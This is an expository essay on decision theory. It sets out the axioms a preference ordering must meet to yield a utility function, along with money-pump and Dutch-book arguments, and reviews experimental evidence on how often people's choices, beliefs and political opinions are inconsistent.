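# Inconsistent human beliefs and preferences, and whether they can be combined into one coherent utility function

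## What does it take to have a coherent utility function?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. In its standard model, a rational agent has a set of probabilities, which describe what it believes, and a utility function, which describes what it wants by assigning higher numbers to options it prefers. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Much of modern economics rests on this model, and many philosophers treat it as an account of what rationality is.

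Real people's preferences fit a coherent utility function badly. People reverse their choices when the same options are worded differently, they hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and they want different things from one another. So it is an open question whether anyone could turn the actual preferences of one person, or of a whole population, into a single coherent utility function, and what would have to be discarded to do it. The answer depends largely on the conditions preferences must meet before a utility function can describe them, which are few but quite easy to violate.

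### From a ranking to numbers

A person's preference relation describes which options she prefers to which others, and which she finds equally good. It is complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C (with the same rule for options she finds equally good). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. When both conditions hold, we can rank the options from worst to best, allowing ties, and use each option's position as its utility.

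If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can represent her preferences. It would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

Such cycles can arise from sensible reasons. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because each is more prestigious and the difference in pay is small. But the academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh prestige.

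Ties can cause the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker may find every cup exactly as good as its neighbour, yet clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. A utility function would have to give neighbouring cups equal numbers, and therefore give all 1,000 cups the same number, so it could not represent her preference for the unsweetened cup. Completeness can also fail, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

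Even when a ranking yields a utility function, the numbers give only the order of the options, so averaging them makes no sense. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better. Comparing gambles requires numbers that also measure how far apart the options are.

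### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such numbers from preferences alone. They used preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes.

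Continuity, the third axiom, rules out infinite gaps in value. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A to B, and she must prefer B to some gamble with a low enough chance of A. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who violates this axiom because she prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for the extra candy bar.

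The remaining axiom, independence, is the one that theorists most often give up. It requires that a preference between two gambles not change when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. These preferences seem natural, but they violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. If the utility of nothing is 0, her first preference requires u($1M) > ½ u($3M). Her second requires ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), which is the same as ½ u($3M) > u($1M), so no utility function can represent both.

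The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function describes her preferences, not her thought process, so she need not calculate anything or have heard of utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory illustrates the measurement with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets utility 1. To place Bangkok, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chances until she finds it exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets utility ¾. Independence then lets us replace Bangkok with that lottery inside a larger gamble. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam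 must therefore be as good to her as a ⅜ chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and both gambles have an expected utility of ⅜. Every lottery over the three holidays likewise reduces to a chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and she prefers whichever lottery gives the bigger chance of Cardiff.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be at 4, three quarters of the way up. This new scale would describe her preferences just as well. It is related to the old one by u′ = 4u + 1, a conversion like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and unit, which are free choices. This does not matter for one person, but it means that we cannot add one person's utilities to another's without some further way of comparing them.

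### The money pump

The results above show when numbers can represent preferences. Many decision theorists also claim that a rational person's preferences must satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955.

Suppose Marta's preferences form a cycle, so that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each preference is strong enough that she would pay 1 euro to swap the worse item for the better. She starts with C and pays a trader 1 euro to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has C again but is 3 euros poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops her from making the same trades again.

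The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences identifies two assumptions in the argument. Marta must be able to combine the items with money, and however much she has already paid, there must be some sum she would give up for the next swap. If she stopped caring about the swaps after the second euro, she would stop paying.

### The matching argument for beliefs

Beliefs come in degrees, and the laws of probability constrain them. Each degree is a number between 0 and 1, and anything certain gets 1. If two things can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So the probability of rain and the probability of no rain must add up to 1.

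Suppose Marta assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. If her degrees of belief set the prices at which she will bet, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth 1 euro if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends 1.20 euros and gets 1 euro back whether or not it rains. If she had assigned 40% to each instead, she would sell both tickets to a bookmaker for a total of 80 cents and owe him 1 euro.

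Bets that together guarantee a loss form a "Dutch book". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if a person's betting prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at those prices so that the person loses money whatever happens. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The converse matters because the risk of a guaranteed loss would not be a reason to avoid incoherence if coherent people faced the same risk.

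The Dutch book argument concerns degrees of belief and does not support transitivity or independence. Someone whose degrees of belief avoid a Dutch book could still have cyclic preferences.

### Do these arguments show that incoherence is irrational?

One reply to the money pump is that Marta could foresee it. Suppose she knows that the trader will make exactly three offers, and she reasons backwards from the last. If she holds A at that point, she will pay to swap it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with C and 3 euros down, while refusing it would leave her with B and 1 euro down. She prefers B, so she will refuse. The first offer is then a choice between paying 1 euro for B and keeping C, so she pays for B and makes no further trades.

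Gustafsson accepts this reply and finds the standard pump unconvincing because of it, so he rearranges the offers. In his Upfront Money Pump, applied here to Marta, she again starts with C and knows everything in advance. The trader first offers to leave her alone, with C, for 1 euro. If she refuses, he offers to swap her C for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for B, also at no charge. Reasoning backwards again, she sees that she would take B at the last offer, because she prefers it to C. The offer before it is therefore a choice between A and B, and she would take A. Because she foresees this, she treats the first offer as a choice between C less 1 euro and A. She prefers C to A by enough to pay the euro, so she pays it, though she could have kept C for nothing by refusing all three offers.

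Marta could resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Gustafsson responds that when the last offer arrives she still prefers B to C, all things considered, so sticking to the plan means choosing against her own preference. If the plan has changed what she prefers, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If she says that she now cares about not being exploited, he replies that any earlier loss is a sunk cost by the time of the later offers.

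These replies rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. The principle is plausible, but it is more or less what defenders of resolute choice deny, so I doubt the pump will persuade anyone who already rejects it. On Gustafsson's view, it is enough that cyclic preferences would force a person, in some possible situation, to pay for what she could have kept for free. He does not claim that people with such preferences tend to lose money. He builds further pumps against violations of completeness and independence, using somewhat more assumptions. For continuity he has only something close to a pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to hand something over.

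Some philosophers reject transitivity more directly. Larry Temkin has argued that different features can matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might matter between one pair of cars, safety between another, and beauty between a third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, John Broome answers that if the comparison changes what a car is like for the buyer, the description of the option should include that change, and if it doesn't, the comparison should not affect the ranking. But if we can redescribe options freely, we can make any sequence of choices consistent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. This requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which a purely formal theory was supposed to avoid.

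The Dutch book argument faces similar objections. Marta can decline to bet. Her incoherence could also bring her a sure gain instead of a sure loss, if a bookmaker mistakenly took the wrong side of the bets. And a person may be willing to take either of two bets but not both. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet, but not $4 on both.

A better reading, which some philosophers find in Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. Together, the two weather tickets guarantee one euro. Marta values that euro at 1.20 when it comes as two tickets and at 1 when it comes as a coin, and she is inconsistent in this way even if no bookmaker exploits it. This reading still does not settle what rationality requires. Someone who is less than certain of a mathematical theorem, because she has not heard that anyone has proved it, also breaks the laws of probability,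 and it seems harsh to call her irrational.

The representation theorems hold whichever side of this dispute is right. Even if Marta's cycle were entirely reasonable, she would still have no utility function, and giving her one would mean overruling at least one of her three preferences.

### Three different problems

Marta's own preferences are inconsistent with one another, and the question is which of them to change and on what authority.

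Preferences can also conflict between people, even when each person is coherent. If Jonas ranks a new road above a new park and Ines ranks the park above the road, they can both satisfy all four axioms. A single utility function for the two of them must still favour one project or treat them as equally good, and the axioms for one person don't determine how much weight to give each person's preferences.

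Preferences can be coherent and still rest on false beliefs. Suppose someone prefers the coast road because she is sure it is open, when in fact it is closed. Her preferences and probabilities may both be coherent, since giving 100% to "open" and 0% to "closed" obeys every law of probability. But she wants to get home, and a utility function that faithfully recorded her ranking of the two roads would favor the one that is closed.

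## How often do people's choices contradict one another?

To find a contradiction between a person's choices, an experimenter needs several choices and an assumption about what each one reveals. Experimenters find more contradictions under stronger assumptions, so we start with the test that makes the weakest ones.

### Could any utility function explain the choices?

Economists infer preferences from purchases. If Marta buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, they assume she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was also cheaper, she must like the first more, since she could have bought the second and spent the change on more of everything. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of purchases shows that Marta likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y, she never buys y when x would have cost less, because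 that would show she likes y more.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all the purchases maximise some utility function that increases with the amount of each good. The function can value the goods in almost any way, however foolish.

Suppose apples cost 1 euro and pears cost 2, and Marta spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 4 pears. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends 10 euros on 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week, she could have bought the other week's bundle for only 8 euros (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 in the first week, 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 in the second). Her first choice therefore implies that she prefers the bundle with more pears, and her second implies that she prefers the one with more apples. No utility function can give each bundle a higher number than the other.

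Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how serious such a violation is. A purchase counts as evidence against a rejected bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what Marta spent. Lowering e from 1 discards the weakest evidence first, and the index is the value of e at which the contradictions disappear. In both weeks the rejected fruit would have cost 80% of what Marta spent, so any e below 0.8 removes the contradiction and her index is 0.8. Roughly speaking, she wasted up to a fifth of her budget. The contradiction needs the evidence from both weeks, so discarding either week's evidence removes it. If the rejected bundle had cost 9.50 euros in the second week, her index would therefore have been 0.95.

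An index of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that purchases can violate GARP and still score 1 when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because any reduction in e then removes the violation.

### How consistent are ordinary people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by clicking on a straight line on a screen. The line's slope set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other, so the accounts worked like two goods with prices. Only one account paid out, with equal chances for each, and one round counted for real money.

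The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though making 50 decisions gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. Within the Dutch sample, the largest gap was 5.1 percentage points, between old and young participants. Low-income participants scored 3.3 points below high-income ones, and the gaps by education and sex were about half as large as the gap by age.

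These scores overstate how consistent people's choices are. Someone who puts all her points into the first account in every round satisfies GARP, because she maximises a utility function that counts only the first account. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of winning more points by choosing the second. To catch choices like this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every decision to the data. Someone who takes 30 points in the first account and 50 in the second should take 50 and 30 when the prices swap. With these added, the average index fell to 0.733. Only 29 participants almost always put everything into the same account, so most of the fall must come from people who made less extreme versions of this mistake.

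Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the index also had 15 to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan hardly changed the estimate, but the main sample had only 517 households and the margin of error was wide. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment had measured a general ability to make decisions.

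If so, people who are consistent in an experiment should be consistent elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases and gave the customers 22 decisions between two accounts, much like the Dutch ones. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between a person's two scores was close to zero. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

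Consistency did partly carry over from one experimental task to another. When Chen and colleagues had 302 other customers make choices about risk, about sharing money with a stranger and about food, the correlations between their consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. This suggests that the experiments measure something real but narrower than a general ability to choose well. The link with wealth is therefore hard to interpret. Measurement error may also have weakened the supermarket correlation, because the researchers had to reconstruct shoppers' budgets from monthly spending.

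The high supermarket average is also weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems. For each person, Chen and colleagues kept the budgets fixed and shuffled her spending shares among them thousands of times. Fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions were more consistent than the person's actual choices for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. A shopper who spends much the same share on meat every month will rarely contradict herself whatever the prices are, so habit may explain a good part of the average. Tastes also shifted with the seasons, and purchases from spring and winter fitted a single utility function less well than random halves of the same purchases.

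Only 28% of the shoppers had no violations in the experiment, and only 15.5% had none in the supermarket. Still, their violations were mostly small, and they were far more consistent than people choosing at random would be. Only 1.5% of simulated participants who chose at random in the experiment scored above 0.9.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Marta's fruit purchases contradict each other with only two bundles, but a cycle of the kind that a money pump exploits usually involves three or more options. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce such a cycle with five gambles. The first, a, offered a 7/24 chance of $5. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with e, an 11/24 chance of $4. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part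 of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those small differences and choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better chance when comparing a with e.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 whose first choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 students selected from a group of 36 chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and their choices also formed cycles. None of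 them had noticed the cycles, and a few flatly denied them and asked to see the record.

Tversky chose both the students and the gambles to produce cyclic preferences, and he did not claim that preferences are cyclic in general. Small changes to the gambles had a large effect. When he tried the original gambles on 36 new students in a single session, 13 showed the pattern he was looking for, but only 6 did when he widened the differences in the chance of winning.

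The bigger problem is that the choices someone makes most often can form a cycle even if her preferences never did. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom that day. On Mondays her ranking of three places is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. None of these rankings contains a cycle, but over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

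Their test allows for such changes of mind. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, her choice frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor is exactly at the limit, with ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. A colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would be over it, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her majority choices are transitive. She must have held the first two preferences together at least 80% of the time, so if she were always transitive, she would have chosen A over C at least 80% of the time.

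Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices from earlier studies, each pooled across many people. Twelve exceeded the limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that with the right one only one of his students' violations was significant. Later attempts to repeat his experiment did not reproduce the pattern he found, according to a 2016 paper, *Risky Decision Making*.

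Pooled data could hide a few people with stable cycles, but the evidence that many people have them is weak. A person who passes this test of transitivity may still have a different ranking each day, like the professor, and then no single utility function over the three places describes her.

### The Allais paradox

Expected utility requires independence as well as transitivity, and people satisfy independence much less often. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) examined three large panels, including the Dutch one, in which 3,724 people each made 25 choices between two accounts. About 21% had a consistency index of exactly 1, so some utility function could explain their choices. Only five people's choices fitted expected utility exactly.

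One careless click can make someone fail the exact test, which also assumes that people dislike risk. So Echenique and colleagues measured how far each person's choices were from fitting expected utility. In the Dutch panel, the average participant's choices fit only if, in at least one round, she had treated one of the two equally likely accounts as about 2.3 times as likely to pay out as the other, which is a large distortion. This distortion varied just as widely among people with a perfect consistency index, so general consistency is a poor guide to whether someone maximises expected utility. A statistical test that allowed for random error rejected expected utility at more moderate rates.

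The French economist Maurice Allais had found a more specific violation in the early 1950s, using two pairs of gambles. The first pair is

- $1 million for certain, or
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second pair is

- an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or
- a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0. The first choice then requires

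u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M). The second choice requires 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M). These contradict each other whatever the person thinks a million dollars is worth. In the first pair both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million, and the second pair replaces it with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires that this shared part make no difference.

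In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a similar pair of questions to 72 people, with sums close to a month's income. In the first question 82% took the certain amount, and in the second 83% took the riskier option. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the questions from that paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Most of the original patterns reappeared, though they were often weaker.

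All of these questions were hypothetical, and that seems to affect the answers. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. The usual pattern tended to appear when the payoffs were large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize was close to the top one. With some other designs it tended to reverse, so that people chose the riskier option in the first pair and the safer one in the second. This counts against the popular explanation that people overvalue certainty. But it doesn't give expected utility much support, because the reversed pattern also violates independence.

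### Choosing and pricing

In other experiments, people answer two kinds of question about the same options. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of gambles with almost equal average payoffs. One gamble in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose between the two, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

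People often chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the long shot. In one of the experiments, 127 of 173 students did so every time they had chosen the safe gamble. Suppose one of them would sell the safe gamble for $3.80 and the long shot for $5. If these prices are what the gambles are worth to her, she finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.80, and finds $3.80 as good as the safe gamble. But she chose the safe gamble over the long shot, so her preferences are circular.

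The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that psychologists had produced the effect through poor incentives or confusing instructions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed more than a dozen explanations that would have made it harmless to economics, and designed experiments to rule them out. When no money was at stake, 56% of choices of the safe gamble contradicted the prices people gave. With real money, 70% did. Only a little over 10% of choices of the long shot contradicted the prices, so random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the result.

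Someone may choose one bet over another, yet put a higher price on the bet she rejected. According to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), either her preferences are intransitive or she violates procedure invariance, the principle that different ways of asking about a preference should get the same answer. The second explanation seems more likely, because cycles are hard to find when people only make choices. The size of the prize probably weighs more heavily when people have to name a sum of money. But we still couldn't give her a single utility function, because we would get one ranking from her choices and the opposite ranking from her prices.

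### Framing

Wording can reverse choices too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the sure programme. A second group was given the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

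The outcomes are the same in both versions, so a utility function over outcomes has to rank the programmes the same way in both. Each participant read only one version, so the experiment didn't observe anyone contradicting themselves. But if the groups were comparable, at least half of the participants would have answered the other version differently.

The framing effect has held up well, though it is smaller than first reported. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem as part of a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, and found a clear effect about half as large as the original. Anton Kühberger's review of 136 papers, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998), found a still smaller average effect across many kinds of framing experiment, with much variation between designs.

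One objection is that the two descriptions do not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, while "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. The sure programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, so choosing differently would be sensible. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found no reliable effect when he added "exactly" to the numbers. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) reported in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* that the effect survived when they made the meaning explicit. So ambiguity may inflate the effect in the disease problem, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

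### Present bias

People can also change their minds because a date gets closer. Someone offered 100 euros today or 110 next week may take the 100. The same person may prefer 110 euros in a year and a week to 100 euros in a year, since an extra week hardly seems to matter that far ahead. If her preferences keep following this pattern, she will plan to wait for the 110 but take the 100 when the year is up.

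A person may choose 100 euros today over 110 next week, but prefer to wait the extra week for 110 when both payments are about a year away. Economists call this present bias. They usually model it by multiplying the value of everything later than the present by a factor β, which is below 1. Suppose β is 0.9 and there is no other discounting. Next week's 110 euros is then worth 99 to her today, less than the 100 she could have at once. When both payments are about a year away, the factor applies to both, making them worth 90 and 99, so she prefers to wait. If β were 1, she would never switch.

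The most direct test is to have the same people make a choice twice, once in advance and once on the day. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had participants divide tedious computer tasks between an earlier and a later date, then decide again when the earlier date arrived. On the day, participants gave themselves about 9% less immediate work than they had planned. A parallel study with money found very little present bias, with β around 0.97 compared with about 0.9 for work (1 means no present bias). This is likely because people don't have to spend money when they receive it, but they can't put off the tedium of work that is due now.

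In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) gathered 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates differed greatly between studies, and there were signs that researchers reported present bias more readily than its absence.

### Which contradictions are common?

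Almost everyone violates GARP if they make enough choices, but the violations are usually modest in money terms. Stable cycles seem to be rare, and the best-known evidence for them has not held up. Violations of independence are common, though the one Allais described depends heavily on the stakes and the design. Present bias is fairly well established for unpleasant work and much less so for money.

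The most reliable contradictions are preference reversals and framing effects. In both, the experimenter changes something that isn't an input to a utility function, such as whether people choose between options or name a price for each, or whether a programme's results are described as lives saved or as deaths. A utility function often describes a person's choices fairly well when the questions are all asked the same way. Describing her choices when they are asked another way may require a different function, and neither set of answers shows which function represents her actual preferences.

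## Are people's beliefs and moral values consistent, and are they true?

The beliefs behind people's choices can be false or contradictory. A belief is false if the world isn't as the believer thinks it is. Beliefs are contradictory if they can't all be true. Anyone with contradictory beliefs has at least one false belief, but someone can be wrong about nearly everything without contradicting herself.

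### Most people are wrong about something

We can show that many people hold false beliefs even if we don't know which beliefs are true. Suppose people are divided between several views on one question, and no two of these views can both be true. Then at most one group is right, and even if it is the largest group, everyone else is wrong.

Religion is the obvious example. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), 28.8% of the world's people were Christian in 2020, 25.6% were Muslim, 24.2% had no religious affiliation, 14.9% were Hindu and 4.1% were Buddhist. If each group has its own view of which gods exist and what they have revealed, and at most one of these views is wholly true, then at least 71.2% of people are at least partly wrong.

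These figures count affiliation, not belief. The unaffiliated include agnostics, who may hold no belief that could be false, and some Hindus and Buddhists don't think their religion excludes others. On the other hand, Pew counts all Christians as one group, though Catholics and Protestants contradict each other on several points of doctrine.

Narrowing the question to whether Jesus was divine avoids most of these problems. Christianity teaches that he was, and Islam teaches that he was not. If Christians and Muslims believe what their religions teach, at least a quarter of humanity is wrong, whichever religion is right. This argument can't show that *most* people are wrong, because a majority may hold the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

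### How a false belief affects a preference

Suppose Marta has a cold and wants to be well by Friday. Being well by then has a utility of 1 for her and still being ill has a utility of 0, while the side effects of an antibiotic would lower her utility by 0.05. She believes the antibiotic would raise her chance of recovering in time from 50% to 80%. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for not taking it, so she wants the antibiotic.

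But viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work against bacteria. Her chance of recovery is 50% either way, so taking the antibiotic is really worth 0.45 to her and not taking it is worth 0.5. Her preference for the antibiotic is mistaken by her own standards, even though it follows from what she believes.

In this case it is easy to separate the belief from the desire. It would be harder with someone who wants to go on a pilgrimage because God commands it. If there is no such god, we can't simply correct a probability and recalculate, because it isn't clear what he would want instead. He might still value the journey for the company, or he might see no point in it at all. (Whether better information would give people coherent preferences is a separate question.)

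### The conjunction fallacy

Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

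This mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and would sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays 1 euro if she is a bank teller. After both trades, the person is down 10 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person loses another euro. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays.

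Critics say the students may have understood the question differently from how it was intended. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", the words "bank teller" might suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the mistake. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999) that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that they do much better when asked how many women in a group fit each description. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of the two statements they would rather bet on, without using the word "probable", 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

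Far fewer people make the mistake when asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks, 65% of participants made it when giving percentages and 25% when estimating how many people out of 100 were affected. So the wording of the question probably accounts for much of the 85%, but not all of it. The results also suggest that a person may not have a single set of probabilities that stays the same however the question is asked.

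### Do people have stable political opinions?

Surveys of political opinion raise the same doubt. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their opinions on different issues were also weakly connected. The average association between positions on domestic issues was 0.23 for the public and 0.53 for congressional candidates, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association.

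Neither finding is a contradiction in itself. People can change their minds, and they can consistently want both lower taxes and more public housing. But Converse thought that many respondents had no real opinion. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse inferred that a minority had firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random.

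Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the instability came from the questions. If a question is vague, someone with a fixed opinion may answer it differently each time, and the length of the gap between interviews will again make no difference to how much the answers vary. When Achen corrected for this measurement error, opinions looked very stable. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported him in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged each person's answers to many questions on related topics and found that people's positions became much steadier.

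Averaging shows that people have stable general leanings, but someone can lean left for decades without having a settled view on who should run the power stations. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found that views on particular policies were stable mainly among people who knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. So measurement error explains some of Converse's result, but many people probably don't have a stable preference on many policies.

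### Do people believe contradictory conspiracy theories?

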